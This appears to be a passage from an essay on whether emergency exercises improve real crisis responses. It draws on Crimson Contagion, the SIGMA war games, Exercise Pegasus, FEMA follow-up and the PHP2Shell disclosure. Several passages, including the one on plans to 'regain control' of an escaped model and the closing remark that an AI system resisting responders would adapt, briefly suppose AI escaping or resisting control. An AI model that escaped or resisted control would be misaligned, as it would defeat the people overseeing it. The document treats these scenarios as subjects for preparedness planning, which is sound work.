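Crimson Contagion, an exercise the US Department of Health and Human Services ran between January and August 2019, simulated the spread of a flu virus that reached Chicago from China and killed 586,000 Americans. The draft after-action report, which *The New York Times* published in March 2020, described shortages of money and medical supplies and confusion over which federal department was in charge. All three problems recurred within months in the response to COVID-19. In March 2020, President Trump moved leadership of that response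 from the health department to FEMA.

The common criticism that leaders ignored the warning from Crimson Contagion is only partly fair. The exercise ended five months before the first American case. Nobody could have rebuilt the national stock of masks in that time, but leaders could have quickly decided who was in charge.

On 17 December 2019, South Korea's disease control agency held a tabletop exercise about a family who return from China with an unknown pneumonia. Reuters reported that the experts worked out how to identify and test for such a pathogen, and that they used those methods when the first real case appeared on 20 January 2020.

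Of the five cases, this is the best candidate for an exercise that helped. The people who found the gap ran the tests themselves, so they didn't have to persuade another department or wait for a budget, and the outbreak came before any of them changed jobs. But South Korea had also changed its law after a 2015 MERS outbreak that killed 38 people, so that laboratories could use new tests quickly in an emergency. A country without that law could have held the same tabletop exercise and still waited weeks for permission to test anyone. The exercise probably saved days, but the legal change after MERS accounted for most of the speed of the response.

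### The SIGMA games and Vietnam

In April and September 1964, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff held two war games, SIGMA I-64 and SIGMA II-64, to test whether gradually heavier bombing would make North Vietnam stop supporting the war in the South. The bombing failed to do so in both games. North Vietnam's players matched each American step with one of their own, and the United States was drawn further into the war. H. R. McMaster recounts both games in *Dereliction of Duty* (1997). Six months after the second game, the United States began a gradually escalating bombing campaign and landed its first combat troops. By 1968 it had more than 500,000 troops in Vietnam.

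Senior decision-makers played in the games, including McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, and General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, so secrecy and staff turnover can't be blamed here. But the players didn't learn from the games what to do instead. LeMay had wanted a heavy air campaign from the start, so he could take the failure of gradual bombing as a reason to bomb harder. Others could take it as a reason to stay out, but they feared that would mean losing South Vietnam.

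Robert Levine's objections to crisis games apply to this one too, even though later events seem to have confirmed its result. The officials could still have treated the result as a question to test, by writing down how they expected North Vietnam to react if the bombing was working and setting a date to stop if it hadn't reacted that way.

### What researchers have measured

Most studies of exercises don't measure the response to a real emergency. Hsu and colleagues (2004) reviewed 21 studies of training hospital staff for mass-casualty incidents, 17 of them about drills. They concluded that drills can help, but that most of the studies had serious weaknesses. Williams, Nocera and Casteel (2008) found nine studies of disaster training for health workers that met their standard, and judged the evidence insufficient to show that the training works.

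Most of this research measures participants' test scores, their confidence or their performance in another drill. Very little of it measures how they perform in a real disaster. Skryabina and colleagues' 2017 scoping review of health emergency exercises found the same emphasis on what participants had learned and how prepared they felt. These measures have some value, because a nurse who doesn't know where the emergency supplies are will do badly in any disaster, but participants can become more confident without becoming more capable.

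Skryabina and colleagues (2020) came closer to an answer by asking British healthcare staff who had responded to a mass-casualty terrorist attack about the exercises they had taken part in beforehand. Staff generally thought the exercises had helped them. Opinions formed after a real attack are better evidence than a questionnaire completed just after a tabletop exercise. But the staff were still judging their own performance, and those who volunteer for exercises may be keener or better trained to begin with.

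A fairer test would use emergencies that happen often. Suppose 60 hospitals agree to take part, and 30 chosen at random rehearse losing their booking software. Most of the 60 would probably have a real software failure within the next two years, and researchers could then compare how long each hospital took to switch to paper and how many appointments it lost. The comparison would show whether a morning's rehearsal still makes any difference a year later, though not how a government would handle rogue AI agents. Researchers can't run such a comparison for catastrophes that happen once in a generation, so no one can promise proof that exercises improve the response to them.

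### How lessons get lost

Exercises usually end with a list of things to improve, but many items have no one responsible for them. A typical item is "Improve coordination between the ministry and cloud providers." The ministry can't do this alone, the cloud providers never agreed to it, and no one will face consequences if it is still undone next year.

An item with an owner may still lack a budget. The people who attend an exercise seldom control much money, and the fix has to compete with current problems. Preparations for a no-deal Brexit had a deadline, unlike those for a pandemic, so it was reasonable for each official to work on Brexit in any given week. Together, these choices delayed pandemic preparations. Responding to one disaster can also displace exercises for another. According to the Congressional Research Service, FEMA cancelled most of its 2020 national exercise, which was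 about cybersecurity, because it was busy with Covid-19.

When staff leave, an organisation loses whatever they learned from an exercise but never wrote down. This particularly affects the most reliable benefit of a tabletop, knowing whom to call. If a fifth of an organisation's staff leave each year, only about half of those who took part in an exercise will still be there three years later (0.8³ is 51%). GAO found that more than 4,300 employees left FEMA in the 2025 fiscal year, 55% more than the year before, and FEMA officials said the agency had lost institutional knowledge.

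Secrecy keeps lessons from people who need them. According to Peters, the Inquiry heard that central government had kept the lessons of Cygnus from local government, which is responsible for social care in England. The usual argument for secrecy is that a report could help an attacker. That argument was never strong for Cygnus, because a flu pandemic has no attacker, but it is much stronger for an exercise about AI-enabled cyberattacks.

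In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke argues that some plans are never meant to work, and that organisations produce them to persuade others (and often themselves) that they have a danger under control. He calls these plans "fantasy documents". His examples include plans for cleaning up huge oil spills and for surviving nuclear war, which nobody had the experience to write. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, the oil industry had a plan on file for a spill nearly that large, but the barge that was supposed to carry the equipment was out of service.

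An exercise can expose a plan as a fantasy document, which gives the plan's owners a reason to choose an easy scenario or to file the findings where no one will look. AI companies and governments face this temptation because they, too, have to plan for events that nobody has handled before. A plan to "regain control" of an escaped model may reassure a regulator even if no one at the company can describe the first step. Clarke's argument doesn't mean that every such plan is a fantasy. One way to tell is to check whether the organisation has bought anything, hired anyone or practised anything because of the plan.

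### An owner, a deadline and a retest

Emergency managers address this by turning each finding into a corrective action, which is one specific change with a named person responsible and a deadline. They then retest to check whether the change works. In the cloud exercise described earlier, the provider could stop the model quickly only by cutting off the booking system of 60 hospitals. "Review the impact on customers" would be a useless corrective action. A better one would be, "By 31 March, the head of customer accounts gives the duty engineer a list of every hospital that depends on our servers, with a phone number for each. On 14 April, someone from another department picks three at random and rings them at night."

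The retest is the most important part of that example because, without it, the head of customer accounts can send an old list on 31 March and mark the action complete. The tester should choose the hospitals at random, since the owner would otherwise check only the three numbers being tested.

Follow-up deserves more attention than it gets, as some invented figures illustrate. If an exercise has a 60% chance of revealing a problem that later occurs, officials have a 25% chance of fixing what it reveals, and a fix has a 50% chance of making a difference, the exercise has a 7.5% chance of helping. If it were certain to reveal the problem, that chance would rise to 12.5%. If officials instead fixed 75% of what they found, it would rise to 22.5% with no improvement in the scenarios. An organisation that spends its whole budget on simulating a realistic crisis and leaves nothing for the following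 six months is probably dividing the money badly.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended holding a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, covering every stage from the first outbreak to several waves over a number of years. It also recommended that governments publish a report within three months of every civil emergency exercise, unless national security prevented it, and an action plan within six months stating who would do what.

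Exercise Pegasus followed in the autumn of 2025. Participants spent one day each on the emergence, containment and mitigation of an invented enterovirus from a fictional island, according to a government statement (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Players had to try to contain the disease before coping with it, which corrected one of Cygnus's main faults. In January, a minister told the House of Lords that thousands of people had taken part, that interim findings were already going into a new pandemic strategy, and that a fourth phase, on recovery, would follow in the summer of 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

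The UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* draws on early findings from Pegasus and says the full report will follow in winter 2026. That is more than a year after the last of the three autumn exercise days, and the Inquiry had asked for it within three months. Officials can fairly reply that the exercise wasn't over until the recovery phase, but a local health director who wants to know what went wrong in October 2025 has had to wait through one winter and into the next. More encouragingly, some findings reached a strategy within months, whereas the strategy that Cygnus had shown to be inadequate stayed in place for another decade.

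The Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025, updated late November 2026) links to a public dashboard that tracks how governments are carrying out the Inquiry's recommendations. Outsiders can use the dashboard to see which actions are late, but not whether the next response will be better, because a government can implement a recommendation to hold exercises even if the exercises are poor.

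The American equivalent is less open. FEMA runs a National Level Exercise every two years, and the 2026 one began in April and will end in 2027. Its scenario is unusually relevant to AI catastrophes. A transnational terrorist organisation helps to carry out cyberattacks that damage critical infrastructure, and governments and companies have to manage the consequences together. The participants include the state of Colorado and the trade association of investor-owned electricity companies. There are no results yet, and outsiders may never be able to read any, because reports on earlier exercises in the series aren't public, according to the Congressional Research Service.

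The same report describes a long-running weakness in the follow-up. FEMA's guidance calls for every exercise to produce lessons, corrective actions and an improvement plan, but in May 2020 GAO found that the agency had no formal mechanism for tracking them. The Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent department, agreed and set up a "Continuous Improvement Program" and an "Issue Resolution System", which rank disaster after-action reports by priority and set deadlines for completing them. That is progress, but the deadlines are for finishing the reports, and fixing the problems they describe is harder to do on time.

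For the 2026 exercise, the Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could evaluate the findings, track the corrective actions and set aside money for improvements afterwards. The last idea is the most unusual and perhaps the most useful. If Congress appropriated the money before the exercise ended, officials would write their findings knowing that money was available for fixes. They might also exaggerate problems to get a share, so FEMA would need to release the money only for specific corrective actions and hold some back until the retest.

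### PHP2Shell: coordination under pressure

In October 2026, companies and governments had to coordinate their response to PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws that AI had helped uncover in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. The flaws could let an attacker run their own code on a web server. No exercise preceded the response, so the event can't show whether rehearsal works, but it does show which parts of a coordination plan still work when everyone is in a hurry.

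In 2024 PHP had its first outside security audit in years. While fixing one of the audit's findings, a developer noticed signs of what became the more serious flaw. Every possible repair had a drawback, such as breaking other people's software. The security team made decisions by consensus, couldn't agree on a repair and had no proof that anyone could exploit the flaw, so the work stopped and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the delay "a structural failure".

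On 11 August 2026 the security company Calif showed that an attacker could exploit the flaw, and OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. The foundation made the repair its top priority and planned to give the fix privately to the biggest web hosts before the flaw became public.

| Step | What happened |
|---|---|
| Tell the people who can fix it | Worked: several companies reported to the foundation |
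| Choose a fix | Failed for many months after 2024, then worked under pressure |
| Give the largest hosts the fix early | Largely worked |
| Keep the details secret until release | Worked until two days before the planned date |
| Release to everyone at once | Failed: one distributor went first |
| Get every website to update | Incomplete |

The secrecy broke down on 20 October, when the flaws' reference numbers began to circulate online. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that Calif then published a video of its attack by mistake. Calif deleted it, but copies spread and helped others trying to build the same attack. The foundation brought the release forward by a day but couldn't release any sooner because it was still packaging the fix.

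Early the next morning, before the agreed time, the software company Chainguard published the repaired version. This made its own customers safer, but it also let attackers study the repair while everyone else waited for it. This is a coordination failure in the strict sense, since the company that moved first benefited and others bore the risk. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of attacks justified the decision. Barnes (2026) argues in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that those reports don't withstand scrutiny.

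Lorenc had reason to worry, whatever the quality of the reports he relied on. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first known attempts to exploit the flaws came on 17 October, four days before the release. The group could have avoided the argument by agreeing in August on an escalation threshold, such as "if any two members see a real attack, we all release within six hours". It would then have needed a version of the fix ready to ship at six hours' notice. A two-hour tabletop exercise with a single inject, "the details leak two days early", would probably have exposed both gaps.

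Website owners spent the day of the release working out whether they used PHP at all, where to get the fix and how to tell that it had installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Players in Robot Insurgency similarly couldn't identify which facilities to disconnect. Greig reports that hundreds of sites went offline as a precaution, and that by one estimate about half of vulnerable systems might never get the fix, partly because the PHP project no longer updates old versions.

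Even so, the mass break-ins that many people expected didn't come at first. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, credits early warnings given to large hosts, and the luck that the flaws were hard to exploit. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled*, describes the process as in some ways a model, but one that broke down at the decisive moment. In December Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking whether the industry had faced a real emergency or had overreacted. The lack of damage can't settle that, since a small danger and a good response would each explain it equally well. For the same reason, it is hard to credit an exercise when a disaster goes better than expected.

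The foundation has since responded much as an organisation should after a bad exercise. It is moving its security team towards majority decisions, and it says its leaders would now hear much sooner about a flaw whose repair gets stuck. The foundation could test this now by giving the team an invented flaw with two unattractive repairs and timing how long the leaders take to hear of it. Retests matter for the software too. Four weeks after the emergency release, PHP issued another set of critical repairs, one of which dealt with an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

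PHP2Shell was far from a catastrophe. The main visible harm on the day was that sites went offline, mostly because their owners took them down. The response was also easier to coordinate than it would be in most of the crises in AI exercises. The defenders had 71 days between Calif's report and the release, whereas a government facing rogue agents might have hours. They knew what the problem was, so they didn't have to work out whether it was an accident or an attack before acting. Each website owner could install the repair or go offline without asking a minister, a cloud provider or a foreign government. The flaw also stayed the same while people worked on it, but an AI system resisting them would adapt.
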